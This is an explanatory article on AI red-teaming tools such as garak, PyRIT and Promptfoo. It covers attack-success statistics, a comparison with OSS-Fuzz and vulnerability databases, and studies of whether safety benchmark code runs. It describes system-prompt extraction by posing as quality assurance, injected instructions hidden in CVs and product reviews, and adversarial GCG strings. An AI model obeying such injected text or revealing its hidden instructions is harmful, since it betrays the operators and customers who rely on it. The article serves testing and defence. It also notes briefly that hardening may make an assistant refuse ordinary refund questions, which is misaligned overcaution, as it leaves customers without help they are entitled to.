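# Research code and production tools in AI red-teaming

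## What an AI red-teaming tool does

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find behaviour that its developer or operator does not want, such as giving instructions for a crime, revealing a customer's private data or making a payment that nobody authorised. The system is usually a large language model or a product built around one. A large language model is a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and writes a reply to the text it receives, called the prompt. The term "red-teaming" comes from security work, where a red team plays the attacker against its own side.

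People can red-team a chatbot by hand, typing hostile inputs until one works. A red-teaming tool automates this by sending hundreds or thousands of hostile inputs, checking the replies and reporting which attacks worked. Many of these tools began as code that researchers released with a paper, and their users now include people who have never read the paper. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, describes a typical case in which a team has just shipped an internal chatbot and the security department asks whether anyone has tested it. The team downloads a tool that strangers wrote. If the tool finds nothing, the chatbot may be sound or the tool may have missed something, and the team can't easily tell which. Security departments rely on other people's scanners every day. What would let users rely on AI red-teaming tools in the same way?

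### One test from start to finish

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on its website. Before each conversation, the shop's software gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that customers never see. The instructions are to answer questions about orders, be polite, offer refunds of up to £20 without asking a manager, and keep all of this private. The shop wants to know whether a customer can persuade the assistant to recite the system prompt.

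An attack module writes the input. Promptfoo's *Prompt Extraction Plugin*, the manual page for one such module, gives a sample input in which someone claims to be doing quality assurance, says they need to review the bot's initial setup and asks for the full system prompt. The target, which is the system under test, responds. A judge, which can be a simple rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, then decides whether the attack worked. The harness is the software that runs the attacks, calls the judge and stores the results.

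Other tools use other names for the same parts. In garak, an open-source tool associated with Nvidia, the attack module is a "probe", the code that connects to the target is a "generator" and the judge is a "detector", according to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined four of the most widely used tools and found that all four are built as a collection of attacks, each paired with something that evaluates the replies.

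Everything the tool reports depends on the judge. For leaked system prompts, garak has a rule that cuts the hidden instructions into overlapping strings of four characters ("refund" gives "refu", "efun" and "fund") and measures what share of them appears in the reply. A reply that contains all of them scores 1.0, one with small changes of wording scores about 0.85, and unrelated text with a few shared phrases scores about 0.5. If a length limit cuts the reply short but everything in it comes word for word from the instructions, the rule gives it 0.95 by default, since a short excerpt would otherwise score too low. The rule takes little compute and always gives the same reply the same score. But an assistant that paraphrased its refund limit, or gave it in French, would score low despite revealing the secret. Promptfoo's criteria for the same attack include whether the reply reveals any detail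 of the instructions, which can't be determined by counting matching characters.

In garak, the harness takes the name of the target, loads the chosen probes, and looks up which detectors belong to each probe. According to garak's *Reporting*, the log marks every attempt as unsent, answered but not yet judged, or judged. At the end, the user has the full log, a file with only the successful attacks, and a summary to open in a browser. These files are the start of a run record, which is everything someone would need to repeat or audit the test.

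By default, garak's extraction module uses a sample of 50 system prompts from public datasets instead of the shop's instructions. It gives these prompts to the model and tries to extract them, which tests how well the model keeps system prompts secret in general. Promptfoo's module requires the operator to enter the application's real system prompt, so its test is closer to what the shop asked.

Besides a model and a prompt, a deployed application may have filters on its inputs and outputs, documents that it looks up, and tools that act on other systems. A test has to go through all of these to show much about what customers will encounter. The filters might stop an attack that works on the bare model, but the tools might create a vulnerability that it lacks. For example, an assistant that can issue refunds can be tricked into issuing them. According to Microsoft, its red-teaming software,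 PyRIT, can therefore attack a web application through a browser as well as a model through its programming interface.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attacks that adapt

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its trained refusal of certain requests. In direct prompt injection, the user adds instructions that compete with the more trusted ones from the application's designer, for example by telling the shop's assistant to forget its rules and print them. The two overlap, and people often use the terms loosely.

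In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the system will read instead of talking to it directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. In the shop's case, the attacker could put the instructions in a product review that the assistant reads while answering someone else's question.

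Both kinds of injection work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix of that sort. If he is right, a test can estimate how hard the attack has become but can't confirm that the fault is gone.

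A static attack is a fixed list of inputs. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. An adaptive attack changes its inputs in response to the target's replies or defences. In the PyRIT version that Brokman and colleagues describe, one language model writes a message to the target, and a second reads the reply and decides whether the goal has been met and whether to continue. The loop runs until the attack succeeds or reaches a stopping rule. Attacks written by a language model are not necessarily adaptive, because the model can write many different messages without seeing any replies.

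Some attacks are adaptive while they are being developed but static once they are finished. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appears in much of the research, uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The search takes many steps of trial and correction, but anyone can then paste the resulting string into other requests. Such strings sometimes work on other models too.

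### Counting successes

A run usually produces an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. What counts as one attack varies. A tool can try each goal once (one-shot), or try it k times and record a success if any try works (best-of-k).

Suppose that each try has probability p of succeeding and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

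1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 50, this comes to about 92%. The shop could truthfully report either 5% or 92% for the same assistant.

This has misled published research. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. The study drew 392 replies per request for its own method and counted a request as broken if the best reply succeeded, but drew only one reply per request for GCG. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one 50 times, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. With the randomness of the replies set high, the judge counted at least one success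 for 83% of the requests. A sophisticated attack that scores about the same with 50 tries per request may therefore be little better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

The right way to count successes depends on the attacker. garak now reports a best-of-k figure alongside the pooled rate, on the argument that an attacker who can retry needs only one success. That seems correct for system prompt leaks, since the secret is out after the first one. The one-shot rate is closer to what a business cares about when its assistant occasionally insults ordinary customers.

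The formula is only a guide, because real tries are not fully independent. Tries within one conversation share a history, and an adaptive attack uses its earlier failures to shape later tries. If the operator has removed randomness from the replies, fifty identical requests may amount to little more than one try. An operator who watches the logs may also ban the attacker long before the fiftieth.

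A second problem is that p differs from goal to goal, even if the tries are independent, so putting an average p into the formula can give a badly wrong result. Imagine 100 goals and a one-shot ASR of 5%. If every goal has p = 5%, best-of-50 will break about 92 of them. If ten goals have p = 50% and the other ninety have p = 0, the one-shot ASR is still 5%, but best-of-50 will break only ten, and more tries won't break any others. Calculating the best-of-50 chance for each goal separately and then averaging avoids this error.

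*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of p across goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large k, the share of goals still unbroken after k tries shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where α is small if many goals are close to impossible. With α = 0.4, ten times as many tries divide the unbroken share by about 2.5. Attacks differ in α, so their ranking can change as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

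Retrying also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated requests unchanged. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model assessed the answers.

### Four kinds of software

People use "red-teaming tool" for at least four different things, and they make different promises to the user.

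A research repository, such as the original GCG code, is code released with a paper to support its claims. It comes with no promise of releases, fixes or compatibility, and it may not include all the code used to produce the published numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers' code often leaves out the part that calculates the attack success rate (ASR).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare results for different systems. HarmBench is a benchmark for jailbreaks, and AgentDojo is one for agents (models that act through tools) that read hostile data. Results are comparable only as long as the benchmark stays the same, so benchmarks are poorly suited to testing against the latest attacks.

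Scanners such as garak and Giskard come with ready-made attacks and judges, and the user points the scanner at a target. garak's developers compare it to nmap and Metasploit, the standard programs for mapping a network and for trying known exploits against it.

A framework gives users parts for building their own tests. Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT as an "open automation framework", and the company still describes PyRIT's prompts, targets, attacks and judges as interchangeable. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, leaves more to the user. Teams have to bring their own test data and write their own code for custom tests, according to CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre that surveyed 23 red-teaming resources.

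These categories overlap. CSET groups garak with the benchmarks because it relies on fixed data, but garak's developers now list adaptive probes as well. PyRIT, a framework, now includes a command-line scanner. The label matters less than who is responsible for making sure the attacks and the judge are correct. For a scanner, that is the maintainers. For a framework, it is largely the user, and for a research repository, it may be nobody once the paper is out.

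None of the four replaces a human red team. CSET found that most of the tools run prepared prompts through a fixed process, which poorly imitates how a person probes a system. Over half of the tools that could run tests used AI judges, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. NIST treats broad automated assessment and targeted expert work as separate methods, and warns that current evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time or luck would find. The shop could use both. A tool can ask the assistant the same thousand questions every time the shop changes its model. A person who spends an afternoon testing the assistant might notice that it offers everyone who complains exactly £20, and so work out the refund limit without seeing the instructions.

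## What mature security tools provide

A security department that uses a scanner built by outsiders depends on its code, on someone keeping its checks up to date, and on other people being able to reproduce its findings. OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software, is a good example because its documentation covers a fault from the first crash to public disclosure.

### One bug in OSS-Fuzz

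Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to do this for open-source projects for free. By May 2025, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to the project's summary page.

A hypothetical software library reads photo files that each contain a caption and a number giving the caption's length. The library sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies as many bytes as the number specifies. If the number is 80, the last 16 bytes overwrite whatever the program keeps next in memory. An attacker who controls those 16 bytes may be able to use this memory-safety bug to crash the program or take it over.

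Before OSS-Fuzz can find the bug, somebody has to write a fuzz target, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. According to Google's *Architecture*, a maintainer or an outside volunteer can write it. OSS-Fuzz then builds the library and hands it to ClusterFuzz, the system that runs the tests. ClusterFuzz changes bytes in sample photos and tracks which parts of the code run. It keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it further. Eventually one of these inputs has a caption length above 64.

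Writing 16 bytes past the end of a buffer often has no visible effect. OSS-Fuzz therefore compiles the library with a sanitizer, which adds checks to the program and stops it when it accesses memory it shouldn't. The sanitizer has the same role as the judge in an AI test. Its report gives the type of error, here a "heap-buffer-overflow", and a stack trace, which lists the functions running at the time.

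ClusterFuzz saves the input that caused the crash, along with the build, the command line and any settings a developer might need to reproduce it. It then minimises the input, removing as much as it can while still triggering the same bug. A four-megabyte photo might shrink to forty bytes, which makes the bad length much easier to spot. Developers can download both the original and minimised inputs, according to Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz*, a guide for developers of the open-source browser behind Chrome.

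By this point the fuzzer may have found thousands of photos that trigger the same overflow. To remove duplicates, ClusterFuzz computes a signature, which Google's *Glossary* calls the "crash state", from each stack trace. It then looks for the change that introduced the bug by running the saved input on older versions of the library. Each run halves the range, so ten runs are enough to search about a thousand versions.

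ClusterFuzz files a report and copies in the project's owners. A developer adds a line that rejects captions longer than 64 bytes. Google's *Fixing a bug* explains that ClusterFuzz runs the saved input on the latest build once a day and, when the crash no longer occurs, records which changes contained the fix and marks it as verified. The report becomes public once the fix is verified or after 90 days, whichever is earlier. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow a grace period if the developers have scheduled a release within 14 days of the deadline.

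*ClusterFuzz* (Arya, 2019), a talk about the system of the same name, listed only two jobs left to people: writing fuzz targets and fixing bugs. Google has since begun to automate both. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that OSS-Fuzz would attach patches written by an AI agent, CodeMender, to reports of memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. The system checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and doesn't break the project's other tests. Google engineers also review the patches during the trial period.

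### When the fault is in a model's behaviour

Suppose the shop's assistant reveals its refund limit in 3 of 50 tries when someone claims to be doing quality assurance. The shop wants to handle this fault with the same process, but several steps have no direct counterpart.

When an assistant leaks a secret refund limit, nothing crashes. The reply looks like any other sentence, so a judge has to interpret it and may get it wrong. Agents that take actions are sometimes easier to check. If the assistant issues a £500 refund, the payment log records it, and a simple rule that checks the log can be nearly as dependable as a sanitizer.

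The shop can save the input, but running it again usually won't reproduce the leak. Google calls a crash reliable if the program consistently crashes with the same crash state on the same input, so an attack that works 6% of the time doesn't qualify. ClusterFuzz mostly disregards unreliable crashes and files a bug only if the same crash state appears very often. It can search for the code change that caused a crash only if the crash is reliable, according to its *Triaging new crashes*. Chromium's *Reproducing ClusterFuzz bugs* advises developers not to spend too long on a crash they can't reproduce, and lets them close the report if it contains too little to work with. An AI tester who followed that advice would discard a large share of real findings.

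Minimising the prompt is possible but slow. Each time the tool removes a phrase, it has to test the shorter prompt repeatedly to see whether the attack still works. If the shorter prompt works 6% of the time, the chance that 20 independent tries all fail is 0.94^20, or about 29%. In that case, the tool would wrongly mark the removed phrase as essential.

The findings also have no stack trace to group them by. The quality-assurance story and a request to translate the instructions into French may both extract the refund limit. A tool can group attacks by goal or by similar wording, but neither method shows that one fix will stop both attacks.

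Every overflow in the photo library comes from one missing comparison, but a model has no equivalent faulty line. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody can identify which ones cause it to leak refund limits. The shop can still test earlier versions of the system prompt, the filters and the model. With enough tries per version, this may show which change made leaks more likely, but not why.

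Fixing the leak is also less exact than fixing the photo library. The line added to the library blocks every caption over 64 bytes, including ones no fuzzer has tried, and doesn't affect valid photos. If the shop adds a warning to the system prompt, or the model's provider trains the model to resist the trick, the leak rate may fall for some wordings and stay the same for others. The assistant may also start refusing ordinary questions about refunds. The shop could protect this secret completely by removing the limit from the system prompt and enforcing it in the payment software. But this changes only the application, and the model would be just as likely to leak any other secret in its prompt.

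Checking the repair takes more than one replay. If the attack still works 6% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 50 tries will all fail. If the repair has reduced the rate to 1%, that chance is about 60%, and the shop could easily believe the leak was gone. ClusterFuzz's rule for unreliable crashes is closer to what the shop needs. ClusterFuzz closes an existing bug report for such a crash once the crash hasn't appeared for two weeks. Fuzzers often run hundreds or thousands of inputs a second, so two weeks without the crash can include an enormous number of tries. Few teams could afford that many replies from a language model.

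Deciding when to publish is also harder because the fault has no single end date and the same prompt may still work on other companies' models.

These difficulties apply to the model's behaviour, but the software around the model also has ordinary bugs. If the refund tool doesn't check whether an order belongs to the customer, a developer can find the missing check, add it and confirm the repair with a single replay.

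### Metasploit, Nuclei and CodeQL

OSS-Fuzz runs programs to search for unknown faults, while Metasploit, an open-source framework for penetration testing, exploits known ones. In a penetration test, someone tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. Each Metasploit exploit module attacks a particular vulnerability. The tester enters the target's address and chooses a payload, which is the code that runs if the attack succeeds. Exploits and payloads share an interface, so the author of a new exploit doesn't have to write a new payload for it.

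Many Metasploit modules can also check whether a target appears vulnerable without exploiting it. The project asks authors to declare how reliably an exploit works, whether it might crash the service and what traces it leaves, such as files on the disk. Someone testing a hospital's live server can read these declarations before deciding whether to run a module, though criminals can run the modules too.

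Nuclei is a scanner whose checks are short text files called templates. A template contains a request to send and rules for recognising a vulnerable response, for example a status code of 200 and a certain phrase. garak similarly divides the work between probes, which send prompts, and detectors, which check the responses. When a new vulnerability becomes public, anyone who understands it can write a Nuclei template, and users can download it without updating the scanner. The matching rules are the weak point. A template that checks only a server's version number will raise a false alarm if the operator has installed the security fix without changing that number.

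CodeQL, from GitHub, is a static analyser: it examines source code without running it. It turns the code into a database that users can query. A typical query looks for text from a web form that can reach a database command without first passing through code that makes it safe. The result includes the whole path from the form to the command. Some of these paths can never occur, because of a condition elsewhere in the program that the analysis doesn't take into account. Each query therefore has a precision label, and GitHub's default selection favours queries with high precision. Users can choose a wider selection, which may catch more faults but also produce more false alarms. The people who wrote the query provide the label as a guide, so it doesn't measure the error rate on a user's own code.

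These tools produce evidence of different strengths. If Metasploit gives the tester control of the target machine, the attack has clearly worked. A Nuclei match on a version number or a CodeQL path is only a reason to investigate. An AI red-teaming result can be either kind, depending on whether the judge confirmed that an action took place or only assessed some text.

### Shared names, scores and file formats

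Once someone has confirmed the photo library's overflow, other people need a way to refer to it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns an identifier, such as CVE-2017-0144, and a structured record to each vulnerability it publishes. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsors the programme, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. A scanner's report and a vendor's security notice can use the same identifier, so readers know both concern the same flaw.

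The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of mistake. The overflow belongs to CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow. A company that keeps seeing the same CWE number in its reports may change its coding rules as well as fixing each bug.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score depends on eight choices, such as whether the attack works over a network and whether the victim has to do something. A short code called a vector string records the choices, and a formula turns them into the score. Suppose opening a malicious photo lets the attacker take over the program, and two scorers agree on every choice except whether the attack is local or over a network. The scorer who calls it local, because the victim opens the file on their own computer, gets 7.8. The scorer who calls it a network attack, because the photo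 came by email, gets 8.8.

The Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) is a standard layout for result files. A SARIF file contains the name of the tool, the rules it applied and the location of each finding in the code. It can also hold a fingerprint for each finding, so that problems found in earlier runs aren't reported as new. CodeQL and many other analysers can produce SARIF, so a company can collect their results in one place without writing a converter for each tool. The format is an awkward fit for some AI findings. If a chatbot leaks a refund limit, for example, there is no line number to put in the location field.

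NIST maintains the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which imports CVE records within about an hour of publication. NIST analysts have traditionally added severity scores and machine-readable lists of affected products. Automated tools can compare these lists with the software on a company's computers, so mistakes or gaps in the database can make the tools' results wrong or incomplete.

### Missed faults, false alarms and missing records

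A project can spend years in OSS-Fuzz and still contain serious bugs. In December 2024, a GitHub security researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the software that many Linux desktops use to open media files, although OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, compared with 93% for the compression library bzip2. The researcher picked projects where bugs had survived, so the 29 vulnerabilities are weak evidence of how much OSS-Fuzz misses on average. But they show that enrolled projects can be poorly tested. Some fail to build and get no fuzzing at all, while their developers may assume that Google is protecting them.

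A test can also leave out parts of the software. Poppler, a library for displaying PDFs, had 16 fuzzers and coverage of about 60%. But the OSS-Fuzz build left out DjVuLibre, which handles another document format and came with the same Ubuntu document viewer. DjVuLibre had a critical vulnerability, and opening a malicious file was enough to compromise the computer. Similarly, an AI test that covers only the bare model leaves out the shop's refund tool.

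High coverage doesn't show that code is free of bugs, because a line may fail only for certain values. GitHub describes a function that ran 1,910 times without error, although a padding value of exactly 4,312 would have made it divide by zero. Still, GStreamer's 19% coverage was a clear warning to anyone who looked at the statistics. A team testing a chatbot has no comparable count of the behaviours it hasn't tested.

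The number of false alarms depends heavily on how much proof a tool requires. Kilian and Ingram, who work for Google, claim a "near-zero false positive rate" for OSS-Fuzz. They give no measurement, but the claim is plausible because the service files a report only after a crash. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, have had far more false alarms. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

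Correct reports can overwhelm maintainers too. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) describes a shift during 2026 from worthless AI-generated reports to large numbers of genuine findings. The security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same vulnerabilities. ClusterFuzz avoids such duplicates by grouping crashes before it contacts anyone.

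People also disagree about how serious a confirmed vulnerability is. In the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), pairs of cybersecurity specialists independently scored 69 vulnerabilities with CVSS. They chose the same vector string, which records eight choices, for only 8 vulnerabilities (12%). This is a strict test because one different choice counts as disagreement. If agreement on each choice were independent and 77% likely, a pair would match on all eight only about 12% of the time. Different strings can also produce similar scores. The specialists were the inspector general's own staff, and NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and double-check every score. Even so, a company that blocks software releases at a score of 7.0 should expect some decisions to depend on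 who scored the vulnerability.

The database fell behind in February 2024, when NIST's contract for the analysts' work lapsed and processing almost stopped. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of that September, but the backlog grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in early June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The inspector general's office calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 a month to meet that deadline, but NIST never processed more than 5,000.

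Part of the problem was volume, as CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would prioritise certain groups of records instead of trying to analyse every one. It moved the backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can request analysis of a particular record, but they have to know that they need it. A scanner that relies on NIST's product lists may report nothing for a vulnerable computer if the vulnerability has no list.

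The CVE programme also faced possible disruption in April 2025, when CISA's contract with MITRE expired and the agency extended it for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). The programme has continued, and Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reported in September that CISA had set out a framework for improving the programme's data.

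### Seven requirements for a dependable tool

Conventional security tools are an imperfect model for AI red-teaming tools, but their strengths and failures suggest seven requirements. Some of these requirements need adjusting because an AI system can reply differently each time it receives the same prompt.

1. Maintained releases. Users can install a numbered version, find out what has changed since the last one and report faults to someone who is responsible for fixing them. Frequent changes to the code don't meet this requirement if each one breaks users' existing tests.

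2. Correct and repeatable runs. An attack module carries out the attack that its description promises, and the run record lets another person repeat it. ClusterFuzz can expect the same crash from the same input. An AI tool should aim for a similar success rate over many tries, within the range that chance would produce.

3. Measured detection errors. The maintainers know how often the judge reports a success that didn't happen and how often it misses a real one, because they have compared its decisions with cases where the right answer is known. They also state which attacks and parts of the application the test leaves out. GStreamer's coverage figure did this job, although nobody acted on it.

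4. A defined pass mark. Before the run, someone decides which result will stop a release. For a saved crash, the rule can be that it must never happen again. For the refund leak, the shop has to choose an acceptable rate, the number of tries and how sure it wants to be.

5. Current attack content. Maintainers can add new attacks quickly and remove ones that no longer tell users anything. Nuclei makes this easier by keeping templates separate from the scanner, but someone still has to write the templates and check that they work.

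6. Integration. The tool can start automatically when the application changes, and its findings reach the people who can fix them, without duplicates and in a format that their other software accepts.

7. Safe operation. Users can limit a test to systems that they have permission to attack, and they can find out beforehand what it might damage or leave behind. The tool also protects its results. ClusterFuzz hides security bugs from ordinary users by default, because the input that lets a developer reproduce a bug also lets an attacker exploit it.

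## Why most published attack code stays research code

New attacks on language models often appear first in research papers, so a team that wants to try them on its chatbot may have to start from the researchers' code. That code has to run before it matters whether anyone maintains it or how accurate its judge is. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such code runs.

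### Thirty-one benchmarks and two testers

The study, led from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, covers benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (a model's tendency to state false things as fact). The team searched two academic databases for papers published between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 November 2024. After removing surveys and irrelevant results, they had 31 benchmarks, which they believe is every benchmark that qualified. As a control group, they took 382 other papers on the same topics from four curated lists.

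Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tried to run each benchmark's code. They followed the installation guide and ran the example scripts on a server with four powerful graphics processors. If the code still didn't work after four hours of setup and debugging, they marked it as not runnable. When their results differed, the study used the better one. The manual work took more than 220 person-hours.

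The code ran for 68% of the benchmarks, but for only 39% without changes. Only 16% had a flawless installation guide. When the code did run, the testers, who knew the field well, took about two hours on average to get from a fresh copy to a finished example.

The most common faults were mundane ones, such as mismatched library versions and hard-coded paths. A library is ready-made code that a program loads, and a program written for one version may fail with the next. A script with a hard-coded path looks for a file in a folder that exists only on its author's computer. All the failures happened during set-up, so a longer time limit for running the examples wouldn't have helped.

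OpenAI's Python library, which 21 of the 27 public repositories use, is an example of how version problems can affect results. Version 1.0 replaced the command for requesting a chat reply. Four repositories used the old command without recording which version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run all their code. One tester rewrote the commands by following OpenAI's migration guide. The other added code to translate between the versions, or altered the library itself. Both got the benchmarks running, but with slightly different software. If two research groups did this and published their scores, readers would assume the scores were comparable. Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the repairs changed any scores, so the size of the problem is unknown.

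### What the percentages count

All the headline percentages are shares of the 31 papers, and some of those papers have no code. The paper nevertheless states that 61% of benchmark "repositories" require modifications before they can run. The counts behind the percentages are more informative:

| Result | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Hallucination | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
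| Ran after repairs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Did not run | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Repository without code | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No public repository | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total papers | 12 | 6 | 13 | 31 |

The 61% refers to the 19 papers outside the first row. Nine had code that worked after repairs, and the other ten had broken code, only data, or nothing. Of the 24 repositories that contain code, half ran without changes, and repairs brought the total to 21 (88%). Five of the 24 (21%) had a flawless installation guide.

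The first two columns matter most for red-teaming, because hallucination isn't an attack. They contain 15 repositories with code, of which 14 ran, seven of them without changes. These shares are close to those for all three topics, but with so few repositories, a single one shifts a share by almost seven percentage points.

These figures also use a low standard. "Ran" means that the example script finished without an error. The testers didn't check whether it reproduced the numbers in the paper, and a script can finish even if it carries out the attack incorrectly.

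Chu and colleagues found no significant trend in whether code ran or in how well it was written, and they conclude that the problems persisted throughout the period. This is weak evidence, because they divided the benchmarks into half-years containing two, nine, sixteen and three papers, and groups that small would reveal only a very large change. The one significant improvement, in the presence of installation guides, depends on a single repository, since one of the two benchmarks from early 2023 had no guide and every later one with code had one. In a neighbouring field, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and did find modest recent improvement, though large gaps remained. The CISPA study does not cover benchmarks published after November 2024.

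Ordinary attack papers probably do worse than benchmarks. Of the control papers, 44% had a public repository, compared with 87% of the benchmarks. The benchmarks averaged 5.9 out of 10 on Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely errors and poor style, and the control papers averaged 5.2. The benchmarks' developers also changed their code about twice as often. But the testers ran only the benchmarks, so we don't know how many of the control group's 168 repositories work.

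Studies of security research in general give lower figures. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2023) examined 744 machine learning papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022 and found that 60% came without code and 56% of the released code didn't run. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that only 20% of the repositories tested in that study reproduced their papers' results. A later study by much the same team, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2025), covered 2,009 papers, of which 579 had released code or data. Of those releases, 22% ran without edits and another 13% ran after small ones.

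Both of those studies stopped debugging after one hour instead of four, which would lower the share of code that eventually ran. The shorter limit can't easily explain why 22% ran without edits when half of the safety benchmarks did. Age is a more likely reason, since some of the security code was ten years old and the oldest benchmark was about two. Benchmarks are also meant for other people to use, so their authors have more reason to check that the code works elsewhere.

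### What researchers get credit for

Academic careers depend heavily on citations, so Chu and colleagues looked at which benchmarks other papers cite. They counted citations per day since release and left out authors citing themselves. The clearest pattern was that citations go with prominent authors. The correlation with the h-index of a paper's best-known author was 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rankings are identical. (A researcher has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each.)

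Citation counts did not correlate significantly with Pylint scores, how often the developers changed the code, or any other measure of its quality and upkeep. With at most 27 repositories to compare, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Papers whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations per day than papers with no accessible code, while papers whose code needed repairs did not. This is weak evidence that code that works first time attracts citations, because the comparison group contained at most seven papers and the study found no significant difference between papers whose code worked first time and those whose code needed repairs.

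These are all correlations, and several explanations fit them. Famous researchers may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may write better papers. Working code may lead to more citations, but the causation could also run the other way, since a popular benchmark has more users to report its bugs.

The team also surveyed 42 researchers who had worked on language model safety. Thirty-six chose "runnable after some debugging" as the minimum standard for a benchmark's code. Twenty said better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it makes no difference.

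Chu and colleagues blame the way universities and conferences judge research. Peer review and citation counts reward new ideas but don't assess the code repository. The extra work falls on the people who reuse the code, often junior researchers with little influence over how research is judged. This explanation is plausible, but their data can't test it because the researchers who built the benchmarks all worked under the same rules.

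Some security conferences run artifact evaluation, in which a committee tries out the code and data behind an accepted paper (the "artifact") and awards badges for what works. A 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues found that introducing these committees didn't make code more available, but that evaluated code worked more often. At ACSAC, an applied security conference where over 90% of artifacts go through the process, evaluated artifacts were also more likely to run. Some of the difference may arise because authors with good code are keener to submit it, but a modest reward for working code probably produces more of it. IEEE S&P, a leading conference that had no such committee at the time of the study, now evaluates code too and tests it on public research computers whenever possible.

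Code that earns a badge for working around the time of publication can stop working soon afterwards. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes a study of 97 artifacts that had earned one of their conference's highest badges, awarded after independent evaluators reproduced the paper's results. About 12% were missing or incomplete, and another 23 needed unusual hardware or software. The researchers got 43 of the remaining 62 running within an hour, but only 23 took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later.

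### Who is left to maintain the code

Someone has to keep repairing the code after publication, and a university may not employ anyone to do it. According to *Sustaining Research Software via Research Software Engineers and Professional Associations* (2021), academic developers are often graduate students or postdocs, who leave frequently because they lack long-term funding and a career path. When they go, nobody remembers why they made particular decisions, and their successors tend to write new software instead of reusing the old. *An Environment for Sustainable Research Software in Germany and Beyond* (2020) gives the example of a developer whose group leader wants to keep her, but a law on fixed-term research contracts prevents the university from extending her contract, and no permanent post exists.

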